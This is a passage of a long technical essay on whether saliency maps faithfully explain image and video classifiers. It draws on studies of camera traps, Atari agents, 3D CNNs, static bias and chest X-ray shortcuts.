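Localisation scores can't test saliency maps on frames without an object, because those frames have no box to compare with. In *TCAM*, Belharbi, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022) trained a CNN on frames from YouTube videos, labelling each frame with its video's class. The larger of their two collections has 722,040 frames from 155 videos, but only 1,781 test frames have boxes. On those, the box derived from Grad-CAM matched the marked box in 54.5% of cases overall and 42.4% for trains. The maps often marked the railway track instead of the train,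 which Belharbi and colleagues attribute to trains and tracks appearing together. They add that trains are also hard to localise because people often film them from close up in stations, where the train fills the frame.

### Near copies

Nine hundred frames of one clip are far from 900 separate pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ frames come from one clip, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the network's being right on one frame and on another, the frames are worth

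$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 900 frames are worth two. A test set of 100 such clips has 90,000 frames but carries the information of about 200 pictures. If the network gets 80% of them right, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, not the 0.13 that a count of frames would suggest. Heatmaps need the same discount. Someone who scrolls through 900 maps with heat on the player has seen one clip's worth of evidence.

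Near-identical frames are a bigger problem when a researcher splits them at random between training and test sets. If frame 451 is in the test set while frames 450 and 452 are in the training set, the network can get it right by remembering the clip, including the sponsor's board. Many wildlife research teams now guard against this. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, 2026), which used 1.5 million photographs and 243,354 videos from African forests, assigned whole cameras to either training or validation. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) computes its error margins by resampling whole cameras or bursts of pictures, 5,632 groups in all, instead of single images.

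### Cameras that never move

The best evidence on repeated backgrounds comes from camera traps, which biologists leave in one spot to take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Many take a short burst at about one frame a second, in effect a very slow video. Like a video clip, a burst may have a single label for all its frames. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) point out that one species label in the large Snapshot Serengeti collection can cover up to ten frames when the animal is in only a few of them. For their own experiment, they used pictures with a label and a bounding box for each animal.

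Beery and colleagues used pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a CNN, Inception-v3, on pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days, then tested it on the same cameras' pictures from odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine cameras it had not trained on. Among pictures that contained an animal, the network named the wrong animal in 19.1% of those from the familiar cameras and 41.0% of those from the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so the researchers doubt that it explains the difference.

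Training and testing on only the animals, cropped to their bounding boxes, lowered the error rate to 8.1% at cameras seen in training and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping narrowed the gap from 22 percentage points to 11.5, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, repeated the exercise on the same collection with newer networks. They used a detector to crop the animals automatically and, in a further version, a segmentation model to remove the remaining background pixels. Their cropping tests used transformers, not CNNs. The table compares the transformer BEiTV2 with the 2018 CNN.

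| Network and input | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Inception-v3, cropped animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| BEiTV2, whole picture | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| BEiTV2, cropped animal | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| BEiTV2, background removed | 89.2% | 75.5% |

Cropping cut the accuracy gap from roughly 30 points to 15 across the three transformers. Removing the background altogether barely helped further, and it lowered accuracy at the new location for two of the three. So background pixels account for only part of the drop. The angle, distance and type of flash also change with the camera, and the segmentation model made mistakes on infra-red pictures. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which may explain some of the gain.

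Vyskočil and Picek tested two CNNs, on whole pictures only, and both did worse than the transformers at the new location. ResNeXt-50 fell from 86.8% to 35.8%. The lower figure needs some caution because the "new" pictures in the validation set they used come from a single camera.

Models trained on camera-trap images can still do much worse at new locations. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a Canadian study in which the best of six CNNs scored 95.6% at familiar locations but 68.7% at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals", and that its own model's strong test results don't show how it would do at a new site.

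The background at a single camera also changes. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a large model that can name over 800,000 species, at 546 cameras. Without further training, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. They then trained it further on a camera's past pictures and tested it on later ones. At 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the scarcity of pictures of some species and to changes in backgrounds and animals over time. A more careful training recipe brought the average to 82.2%.

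Varied backgrounds in training seem to help. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) describes a bighorn sheep model that did about as well at new sites in the same region, provided the backgrounds in its training pictures were varied enough. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, cut animals out of Serengeti pictures and pasted them onto empty scenes. A detector trained on the mixture scored 8% (±2%) higher at held-out locations. But the empty scenes came from those same locations, so the training data already included the test backgrounds.

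### Palms and porcupines

Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, come close to answering whether a heatmap could have given the warning without a test on pictures from a new camera. They trained a VGG-16 on 111,467 camera-trap pictures of 20 species from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, and it classified 87.5% of test pictures correctly. They had split the pictures at random between training and testing, so the test doesn't measure how well the network does on new cameras.

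The maps looked reassuring, but they were made with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that failed the weight-scrambling test. They highlighted the faces and tails of baboons and the black streaks on the rumps of impala. On nine pictures per species, the average overlap between the marked features and those that trained people use was 0.69 out of 1.

The researchers also looked for the units in the last convolutional layer whose responses were most closely tied to each species. For porcupines, the top unit responded to palm plants, which appear in most of the porcupine pictures, and the next responded to quills. For reedbuck, one of the top five units kept responding to almost the same patch of scenery, because one camera had taken a large share of the reedbuck pictures. A close tie between a unit and a species doesn't prove that the unit drives the score. Proving that would require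 painting out the palms and running the network again. The heatmaps of baboon faces alone would have given a reader no reason to try this.

A saliency map of an image from the new camera is no better. If the network relies on palms to recognise porcupines and the new site has no palms, a CAM can't highlight their absence, just as Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the missing red square in the image of the misclassified sheep.

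Heat on the background at a new site is also hard to interpret. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) shows Grad-CAM maps for a few pictures of a bobcat, a dog and a coyote at unseen locations, with heat on the scenery as well as the animal. The detector had never trained on that scenery, so memorisation can't explain the heat. The detector may respond to grass and branches in general, or the map may be wrong. Studies that compare heatmaps directly with the drop in accuracy are hard to find. A useful one would measure the share of heat on the background for each species at the familiar cameras, and check whether the species with the most background heat lose the most accuracy at new ones.

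Researchers still use heatmaps in place of testing a network on photographs from new locations. For *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) photographed the bark of 20 tree species in four districts of Bangladesh, taking 10 to 40 pictures of each tree. They recognise that a network could learn a site's background instead of the trunk, and conclude from Grad-CAM, backed by faithfulness and weight-scrambling checks, that theirs relies on bark. They may be right, but one species, *Casuarina equisetifolia*, grows only on the coast, where they sampled a single district, so they have no photographs of it from another district on which to test the network. The review by Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, recommends Grad-CAM to ecologists but advises testing the maps by altering the picture.

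### Maps that jump between frames

Heatmaps drawn on each frame of a clip may flicker even when the scene hardly changes. Some of this flicker comes from how the maps work. Suppose a network takes the largest response anywhere in a feature map as its score (max pooling). In one frame the response to a player's racket is 4.01 and the response to the shoes is 4.00, and in the next frame the two are reversed. The score is 4.01 both times, but HiResCAM puts all its heat on the racket in the first frame and all of it on the shoes in the second. Both maps are faithful because each shows the response that set the score, but neither shows that the other response was almost as large.

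Other jumps in the map between frames come from the saliency method. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have weights 1 and −1 and values 3 and 1, the score is 2. When a cloud moves away and both pixels brighten by 4, the score is still 7 − 5 = 2 and the plain gradient is unchanged, but gradient times input changes from 3 and −1 to 7 and −5. If the map shows absolute values, the second pixel goes from a third as bright as the first to more than two thirds as bright.

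A CAM from a network with average pooling changes smoothly with the feature maps, but people rarely read the whole grid. If two distant cells hold 8.0 and 7.9 in one frame and 7.9 and 8.0 in the next, the hottest point jumps across the picture.

Belharbi and colleagues noticed that the CAMs of near-identical frames mark slightly different parts of an object, so they merged the CAMs of neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value at each position. Merging in one earlier frame raised the share of correctly placed boxes from 70.5% to 73.0%. Going back more than four frames gave worse results than not merging, probably because the object had moved.

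In *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, Noh and Chan (2026) measured how much saliency maps flicker between frames in 2,552 heart-ultrasound videos. Their networks outline a heart chamber rather than classify images, but the encoder stage processes each frame separately, as a still-picture CNN does. They correlated the Grad-CAM maps of different frames, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 no relation. At the encoder's deepest layer, the average correlation was 0.18 for adjacent frames and about 0.1 for frames four to ten apart. Maps from near the network's output were far steadier, so flicker depends on the layer a map comes from. Noh and Chan stress that their figures can't separate a real change in what the network uses from instability in the map.

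Making the video from still pictures can remove part of that ambiguity. In *The Weighting Game*, Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) turned photographs into 150-frame clips that zoom slowly in and out, so the contents stay the same, and correlated the maps of consecutive frames. They also compared the map of a zoomed picture with the zoomed map of the original, which should match if the method follows the objects.

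A steady map isn't necessarily a good one, though. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) rates maps by how much their highlighted regions overlap from frame to frame and how little the centre of those regions moves. With a fixed camera, a map that highlighted the same fence post in every frame would get a perfect score, even if the post had no effect on the network's output.

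### Moving the tunnel

Video games allow a stricter test, because a researcher can change the scene and let the game redraw the picture. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied game-playing agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which move earns the most points. These agents used CNNs that take the game screen as input and score each possible move, so researchers can draw saliency maps for them as they would for a classifier.

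Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how other researchers had used such maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. In every claim, the researchers took the hot area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. The papers included further tests of only 3 claims, one using maps from more runs of the game and two altering the screen, for example by adding an object.

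Their best-known experiment concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Good players open a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets behind the wall. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves.

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of the games with an editable internal state, to shift the bricks sideways. The heat on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so distance from it might have explained the change. To test this, they moved the ball and the paddle to the left as well. The original pattern still didn't return, so the heat depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

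The first map may still have been faithful, because the agent may really have used that tunnel in that place. Its network ends in dense layers, which can treat the same pattern differently in different parts of the screen, and the agent may have opened tunnels mostly on one side in its own games. The mistake was inferring a general skill from one highlighted patch.

The other two experiments used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as hot as the player's own figure, so the agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs for each change, the agent earned fewer points, usually because it died early. The score therefore did matter to the agent, as the map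 had suggested. Yet the heat on the score stayed close to its original course whether the agent lost many points or few, and the correlation between the change in heat and the change in points was at most 0.27.

In the last experiment, an enemy's heat on the saliency map had little relation to its distance from the player, although to people watching the maps, enemies had seemed obviously hotter when they were near, as if the agent had learned to watch for danger. Over 1,000 frames, heat and distance were almost unrelated for three of the five enemies and weakly correlated in the expected direction for the other two (−0.30 and −0.28). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and farther themselves, those two correlations shrank to 0.04 and −0.03.

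Changing the game's state tests more than changing its pixels does. The game could never produce a screen with a grey or blurred patch painted on it, which raises the same doubt as the grey rectangle under the train. A patch also can't test an idea such as "tunnel", because covering the gap in the bricks removes that tunnel without showing what the agent would do with one elsewhere. If the researcher moves the tunnel by changing the state, the game draws a legal screen, and the researcher can let the agent play on and watch what it does. The evidence is limited to two games and one type of agent, but the reasoning applies to any picture of a scene that someone can rearrange.

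The scene in a wildlife photograph can't be rearranged afterwards, but a simulated scene can. In *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Morris and Perona (2019) offered contestants synthetic camera-trap pictures for training, made with a program that can vary the animals, trees, bushes and rocks. The same program could place one animal among palms and then on open grass to show how much the class score changes.

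## Networks that see several frames at once

A single frame often can't show whether a tennis player is swinging the racket or only holding it. A 3D CNN's filters span several frames as well as an area of the image, so a feature map can respond to a racket moving from left to right. The class score can therefore depend on motion, and the saliency map has a time axis, which people take to show when the decisive evidence occurred. One reason this axis can mislead is that the network's last layers retain little temporal resolution.

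### Sixteen frames, two time steps

Many studies of saliency maps for video use the C3D network, which Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. It takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, or about half a second of video at 30 frames a second. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels across 3 frames. The first pooling step keeps all 16 time steps, and each of the next three halves the number. The last convolution therefore produces feature maps with 2 time steps of 7 by 7 cells.

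Grad-CAM needs almost no change to work on such a network. The usual version averages the gradients over time as well as over space. If the last layer has $T$ time steps of $Z$ cells each, then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{TZ}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{tij}}, \qquad L_c(t,i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{tij}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the clip. For C3D, this means stretching 2 values over 16 frames. Suppose a cell holds 8 at the first time step and 0 at the second. Blending neighbours by distance gives 8 in frames 1 to 4, then 7.5, 6.5 and so on down to 0.5 in frame 12, and 0 in the last four frames. A viewer would see the evidence fade frame by frame, but the fading comes from the blending and isn't present in the network's last layer. If the racket hit the ball in frame 7, the map couldn't single out that frame.

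Each of the two time steps in C3D's last feature maps can draw on all 16 frames of the clip, so heat in the first half may come from something that happened in the second. Calculated layer by layer, the receptive field of each cell in those maps is 68 frames long, more than four times the length of the clip. C3D also ends in dense layers, so Grad-CAM's single weight per feature map causes the same problem in time as in space. If a response raises the score only at the second time step, the map can still highlight the same kind of response at the first.

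In *Saliency Tubes*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) adapted CAM to video in a similar way. They multiplied the last feature maps of a 3D CNN by the class weights, dropped those with small weights, and stretched the rest over the 16 input frames. In a clip labelled "open door", filmed with a body-worn camera, the heat stayed on the area where the door had been after the door had left the picture. The network may have counted the emptied space as evidence of opening, or the stretching may have carried earlier heat forward, and the map looks the same in both cases.

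They also compared maps for a clip of someone stirring. The maps showed heat in every frame for a network that processed frames separately, but only in the frames with movement for the 3D CNN. They took this as confirmation that 3D CNNs learn motion. They may be right, but they judged the maps by eye, and the two networks differed in more than their filters.

### Heat at both ends of the clip

Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) measured the time axis instead of looking at it. In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, they took a C3D trained on about a million sports videos and explained its answers for 1,000 test videos. Their main method was deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the score among the pixels of all 16 frames, so it needs no stretching. They added up the relevance $R_{p,t}$ of all pixels $p$ in frame $t$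 and computed each frame's share:

$$P_t = \frac{\sum_p R_{p,t}}{\sum_{t'}\sum_p R_{p,t'}} .$$

If the shares were even, each frame would get 6.25%. Averaged over the videos, the shares were high at both ends and low in the middle. Anders and colleagues fitted a parabola to them, and its rounded coefficients give a little over 9% for the first and last frames and about 4% for the middle ones. They call this the border effect. Maps based on squared gradients also showed it, so it doesn't come from one method's rules.

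An untrained copy of C3D gave the opposite pattern, with slightly more relevance in the middle frames. The network's layout would produce this by itself, since the middle frames have more connections to the output. The border effect must therefore come from training.

Anders and colleagues then changed the spacing of the frames without retraining the network, going from a single frame repeated 16 times to consecutive frames and finally to every 32nd frame. The border effect was strong at small spacings and shrank as the spacing grew. They interpret the effect as compensation for short snippets. The network was trained on half-second pieces of much longer videos, and the first and last frames of a piece are the closest to what happened before and after it. Wider spacing covers more of the video, so the network would have less to compensate for.

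This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a second network on longer snippets to test it. Padding could also play a part. A CNN usually adds blank frames before and after the clip so that its filters can cover the ends. A filter that detects change over time might have weights −1, 0 and 1 on three successive frames. If a pixel stays at 5 throughout the clip, the filter's response after the ReLU is 5 at the first frame, where it compares a blank frame with a bright one, and 0 at every other frame. A filter with the signs reversed responds only at the last frame. When all 16 frames are identical, such filters therefore respond only at the two ends. Few filters in an untrained network would detect change this cleanly.

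On either account, high relevance in a clip's first and last frames provides little information about the sport. Suppose a program cuts frames 101 to 116 from a tennis match, and the map is hottest on frames 101 and 116. If the program had cut frames 109 to 124 instead, the heat would tend to move to frames 109 and 124, although the match was the same and frame 109 was one of the coolest in the first clip.

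The effect also makes individual maps harder to interpret. When Tran and colleagues traced some of C3D's responses back to the pixels, they observed that the network responded mainly to appearance in the first few frames and then tracked the motion. They used a different method, on single feature maps, so the comparison is rough. But heat on the opening frames would partly be expected from this network whatever the clip shows.

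Anders and colleagues also found a "lookahead effect", in which later frames get more relevance than earlier ones. It was strong only for snippets from the very start of a video. They suspect this is because videos often open with title screens, which contain nothing about the sport. If so, the map reflects a real feature of the data. The evidence is weaker than for the border effect, because the squared-gradient maps put more weight on the earlier frames instead.

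The finding can be applied by giving the network only every second frame. This raised the share of videos with the correct sport among its top five answers by about one percentage point, from 60%, without retraining.

### Why the first frame is so often the hottest

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (October 2026), in *READ*, studied VideoMamba, a newer video model that is a state-space network rather than a CNN. It cuts the frames into patches and processes them in sequence, updating a running summary in which older patches gradually fade. One pass runs backwards, from the last frame to the first, and the classifier uses the summary from the end of that pass, when the first frame's patches have had the least time to fade.

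In a test on 300 clips of human actions, the first of the 16 frames had the highest score in 86.7% of clips under Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and in 67.0% under MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation made for Mamba networks. Under Integrated Gradients the figure was 14.7%, much closer to the 6.2% expected by chance. These results are for the middle of three model sizes. On the smallest model, the Layer-CAM figure was 36.7%.

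Trędowicz and colleagues made 40 clips of random noise and correlated each frame's score with its position. For the same kind of model, the correlation was −0.50 for Layer-CAM and −0.51 for MambaLRP, so earlier frames tended to score higher. The content of the frames therefore can't be the only cause of the pattern. Both methods had easily passed the weight-scrambling test, but a map can depend on the trained weights and still favour the first frame.

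They also used instructional videos in which people had marked the start and end of each step in a task. For the middle-sized model, Layer-CAM's hottest frame fell inside the marked step in 17.7% of 300 clips, compared with 44.3% for a randomly chosen frame. Layer-CAM also did worse than random for the other two sizes. Their own method, READ, scored 53% to 59%.

Such a result measures localisation in time, and the same caution applies as with boxes around objects. A network may use frames outside the step that people marked. It may even use the first frame more than the others, since that frame has faded least. A test that restored or removed frames in the order given by the map and tracked the class probability gives some support for this. On the clips of human actions, MambaLRP scored 0.139 and READ 0.144, almost a tie, although MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest more than twice as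 often. Layer-CAM scored 0.049. Part of READ's improvement also comes from its design, since it divides each frame's score by a measure of how much could reach the classifier from that position.

CNNs don't have this scan, so the 86.7% figure doesn't apply to C3D. But a 3D CNN can be checked the same way, by feeding it noise or one frame repeated 16 times and drawing the map. Differences between frames in that map show the influence of position, which the reader can allow for before interpreting a real clip.

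### Still court, moving players

Static bias is a video classifier's reliance on scenery or objects that are visible in a single frame. A saliency map seems a natural way to detect it. *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends Grad-CAM to a video transformer, which is not a CNN. For the class "playing tennis", the map highlighted the moving rackets in one clip, but in another it highlighted the court and not the players.

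In the same paper, they tested which concepts the network's layers respond to. They collected short clips of three concepts (a person playing tennis, a racket and a ball), each in a moving and a still version. They then checked across 30 tennis videos whether moving the network's internal responses towards a concept would raise the "playing tennis" score. In the last layer they examined, the moving versions mattered far more than the still ones. None of the concepts was a court, so this result doesn't show that the map of the court was wrong. A network could respond more to a moving racket than to a still one and still take much of its score from the court.

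Hiley, Preece and colleagues (*Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, 2020) tried to measure static bias in a 3D CNN. They fine-tuned C3D on everyday actions and made relevance maps for 1,010 videos. They then applied a filter along the time axis of each map to find where relevance changed sharply between frames, and counted only those places as motion. Because the filter measures changes in the map rather than the video, it excludes things that move but don't matter to the score.

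The share of relevance that counted as motion was 10.5% with deep Taylor decomposition, 2.6% with Grad-CAM and 36.9% with Guided Grad-CAM. Hiley and colleagues conclude that around 90% of what the network uses is stable over time and probably scenery. They trust Guided Grad-CAM less because it draws on Guided Backpropagation, which overlaps very little with the other methods. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight-scrambling test, which is another reason to discount it.

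The 90% measures how steady the map is, which can differ from how much the network relies on still things. If a player hits one forehand after another from the same spot, the heat may stay on the same pixels, and the filter will count it as scenery even if the network responds only to the swing. If the camera pans, heat on a motionless fence moves across the picture and counts as motion. Grad-CAM's figure is the least informative because its map is stretched from two time steps and can hardly change sharply. Hiley and colleagues noticed that the map barely changed over time and attributed this to the enlargement. The share also depends on how sharp a change must be to count as motion, a threshold they set by hand and advise others to tune.

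### An action on the wrong background

The action-swap test changes the video instead. It cuts out a person performing one action and pastes them onto the background of another, for instance someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The classifier has relied on the person if it names their action, and on the background if it names the action that belongs there.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, December 2025) reports results for several kinds of model. Slow-Only, a 3D CNN, takes widely spaced frames, while CLIP and SigLIP2, which match images with text, received only the middle frame of each clip. All three chose among 400 actions. In a second version of the task, the models chose among five answers, which always included both correct names.

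| Model and task | Names the person's action | Names the background's action | Names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, 400 actions | 11.7% | 26.2% | 62.1% |
| CLIP, 400 actions | 4.3% | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| SigLIP2, 400 actions | 4.1% | 20.0% | 75.9% |
| Slow-Only, five choices | 35.8% | 55.4% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3-78B, five choices | 45.7% | 48.4% | 5.9% |

Slow-Only predicted the background's action more than twice as often as the person's. InternVL3-78B, a large model that takes in video and produces text, predicted the two almost equally often. In tests of the InternVL3 family, giving a model more frames raised the share of answers that matched the person and lowered the share that matched the background, while making the model larger raised only the share that matched the person. More frames therefore seem to reduce static bias, at least in that family.

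The other two figures are hard to interpret without an explanation for the 62%. Some of the wrong answers may come from the pasting, since a pasted person may have ragged edges or the wrong size and lighting, and the network never trained on anything like it. Because the person and background suggest different actions, both actions may also get middling scores, so that a third scores highest. The five-choice version removes most of those third answers, and Slow-Only still favours the background there.

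A related test needs no conflicting background. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) used videos from which a program had removed the person and filled the gap with plausible scenery. On 32 actions chosen because people need to see the frames in order to recognise them, a video transformer's accuracy on these empty scenes was 77% of its accuracy on the originals. With the person kept and the background replaced by a plain colour, the figure was 23%. A plain background is also unlike any training video, so the second figure probably exaggerates. (Their figures for swapped backgrounds are not comparable with those in the table, because they count background answers as a share of wrong answers only. On that basis, Slow-Only's 26.2% becomes 29.7%.)

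The map of the tennis court has two advantages over these tests, since it concerns one particular clip in its original form and points to the court rather than to the background in general. But it doesn't show whether the score for "playing tennis" would survive without the court, or whether the court would be enough without the players. The swap test gives direct evidence on such questions because it changes the picture and records the network's answer. Its percentages, though, are averages over many actions, and the results for individual actions vary widely. When Zhou and colleagues broke down CLIP's results by background, 89% of people pasted into the scene of a weather forecast were classified as "presenting weather forecast", while none of those pasted onto the background of "playing clarinet" were classified as playing the clarinet. Slow-Only's 26.2% could be an average over a similar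 spread, so it doesn't answer these questions for tennis.

One could test this by pasting the players from the clip onto a street and a violinist onto the court. If the network classifies the violinist as "playing tennis", the court is enough to produce that answer. If it still classifies the players on the street as "playing tennis", the court isn't necessary. Both could be true of the same network, as in the example of trains and rails. The heat on the court would be compatible with any of these results.

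Static bias can also be useful, because backgrounds carry information about the action, as a court does for tennis. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on people cut out from their surroundings and tested it on similar cut-outs. In the swap test, its background answers fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips of 50 actions fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Combining the cut-out with the full picture kept accuracy slightly above its original level, but lowered the background answers by at most 3.8 percentage points.

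### Keeping only a small part of the video

The best case for video maps rests on methods that build such interventions into the map. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, introduced one called STEP. It searches for the part of the video that best preserves the answer when everything else is blurred. For a chosen share $v$ of the video, say 5%, it looks for the mask

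$$M_v = \underset{\text{size}(M)\,=\,v}{\arg\max}\; P_c(\text{video blurred outside } M),$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of the class. Left to itself, such a search tends to produce scattered specks that happen to trigger the network. STEP therefore adds a term that favours masks made up of small ellipsoids in space and time, so that the preserved region forms a tube that changes smoothly from frame to frame. The result has a separate mask for every frame and doesn't depend on the network's last layer. It works for any video classifier, but the search takes many runs of the network.

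The masks can expose static bias more convincingly than Grad-CAM does. For basketball clips, they sometimes kept the backboard sharp but not the player, and the probability of the correct answer could stay high with only 5% of the video left sharp. This shows directly that the network didn't need a sharp view of the player, but the player may still have had an effect. Blurred surroundings can also still reveal a court, as blurred foliage could for the coucal.

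Li and colleagues compared STEP with other methods on a 3D CNN called R(2+1)D, whose last layer also has only two time steps for 16 frames. For each map, they started with a blank clip, restored its pixels in the order the map ranked them, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. This average is higher when the map ranks the useful pixels first.

| Clips | Random order | Grad-CAM | STEP |
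|---|---|---|---|
| Sports and other actions (UCF101-24) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Kitchen objects (EPIC-Object) | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Handling objects (Something-Something V2) | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

STEP won on the first set and lost on the other two. Its worst result came on the third, where the classes depend on motion, such as "putting something onto something". A detailed time axis ought to help most there. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may depend on large continuous regions in this set. They also note that smooth maps have an advantage in the test, since restoring one solid block raises the network's response sooner than restoring scattered pieces. The table doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

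The opposite test, which deletes pixels in the order given by the map, was worse. Random maps ranked above Grad-CAM, because deleting small patches all over a clip lowers the network's score sharply even where the patches miss everything important. Much of the evidence for and against particular video maps comes from tests of this sort, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods is not very reliable.

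Some newer methods focus on time, the weakest part of the older maps. READ is one, though its evidence is limited to VideoMamba. Another, *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026), works on any video classifier. It first merges neighbouring frames into groups, as long as replacing a whole group with one of its frames barely changes the network's output. It then estimates the importance of each remaining frame, called a keyframe, using Shapley values, as SHAP does. To remove a keyframe, it repeats a neighbouring one in its place, which disturbs the network's internal responses less than inserting black frames.

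On a 3D CNN for everyday actions, Wijayasingha removed the keyframes from most to least important and averaged the probability of the original answer along the way. A lower average means a better ranking. Random order and Grad-CAM both gave 0.69, so Grad-CAM's ranking was no better than chance, as one might expect of a map with so little resolution in time. Shapley values for the keyframes gave 0.64. Their advantage is real, but the test overstates it because it removes frames the same way the method does when computing the values. They also show only which moments mattered, not which parts of the frame did.

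The first stage of the method may reveal more about static bias than the ranking does. On these clips, an average of four or five frozen frames out of 16 was enough to preserve the network's answer 98% of the time. On the object-handling clips, a different network needed about six and kept its answer only about 90% of the time. Recognising everyday actions evidently requires little of the movement between the keyframes. The order of the frozen frames still carries some information about motion, so the result doesn't prove that a single still would be enough. Repeating the best keyframe 16 times and running the network again would test that.

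## Hospital studies: do the maps warn of wrong predictions?

The most thorough tests of whether saliency maps help people catch mistakes come from medical imaging. X-rays contain many unlabelled objects, such as tubes, drains, monitor wires and the letter marking the patient's left or right side, because the label usually names only a disease. Radiologists have outlined the diseased area on many public images. Several hospitals have also released images of the same kind, so researchers can train a network on one hospital's images and test it on another's. Doctors are also expected to use the maps. Chapagai and colleagues note that an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles.

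### A drain beside a collapsed lung

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 trained on part of a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels cover 14 findings, including pneumothorax but not drains. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then checked the collapsed lungs in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

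The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random positive picture above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. A patient without a drain has usually not been treated yet, so the network did worse on the cases where a warning matters most.

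The gap could have other causes, since the team also expected the cases with drains to have more accurate labels, but later work supports the explanation that networks use drains as a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks recognised pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other, and that the difference was no longer significant once the test set was balanced for drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites the same drain pattern on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and studies shortcuts in MedCLIP, a newer model that matches medical images with text.

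The team found the drain problem by reading through errors, without heatmaps. A heatmap might not have helped much, because one of its coarse cells can contain both the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung.

Some shortcuts have no particular location in the picture. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a CNN on X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% of pictures showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. Rating every Mount Sinai picture as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH picture gives an AUC of 0.861, and a CNN could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of pictures. The pneumonia network reached 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals but only 0.815 on pictures from a third, in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues drew CAM-style maps of the evidence for each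 hospital, so many of the 49 cells supported the right answer that they had to subtract the other hospitals' maps and the average before features such as side markers stood out.

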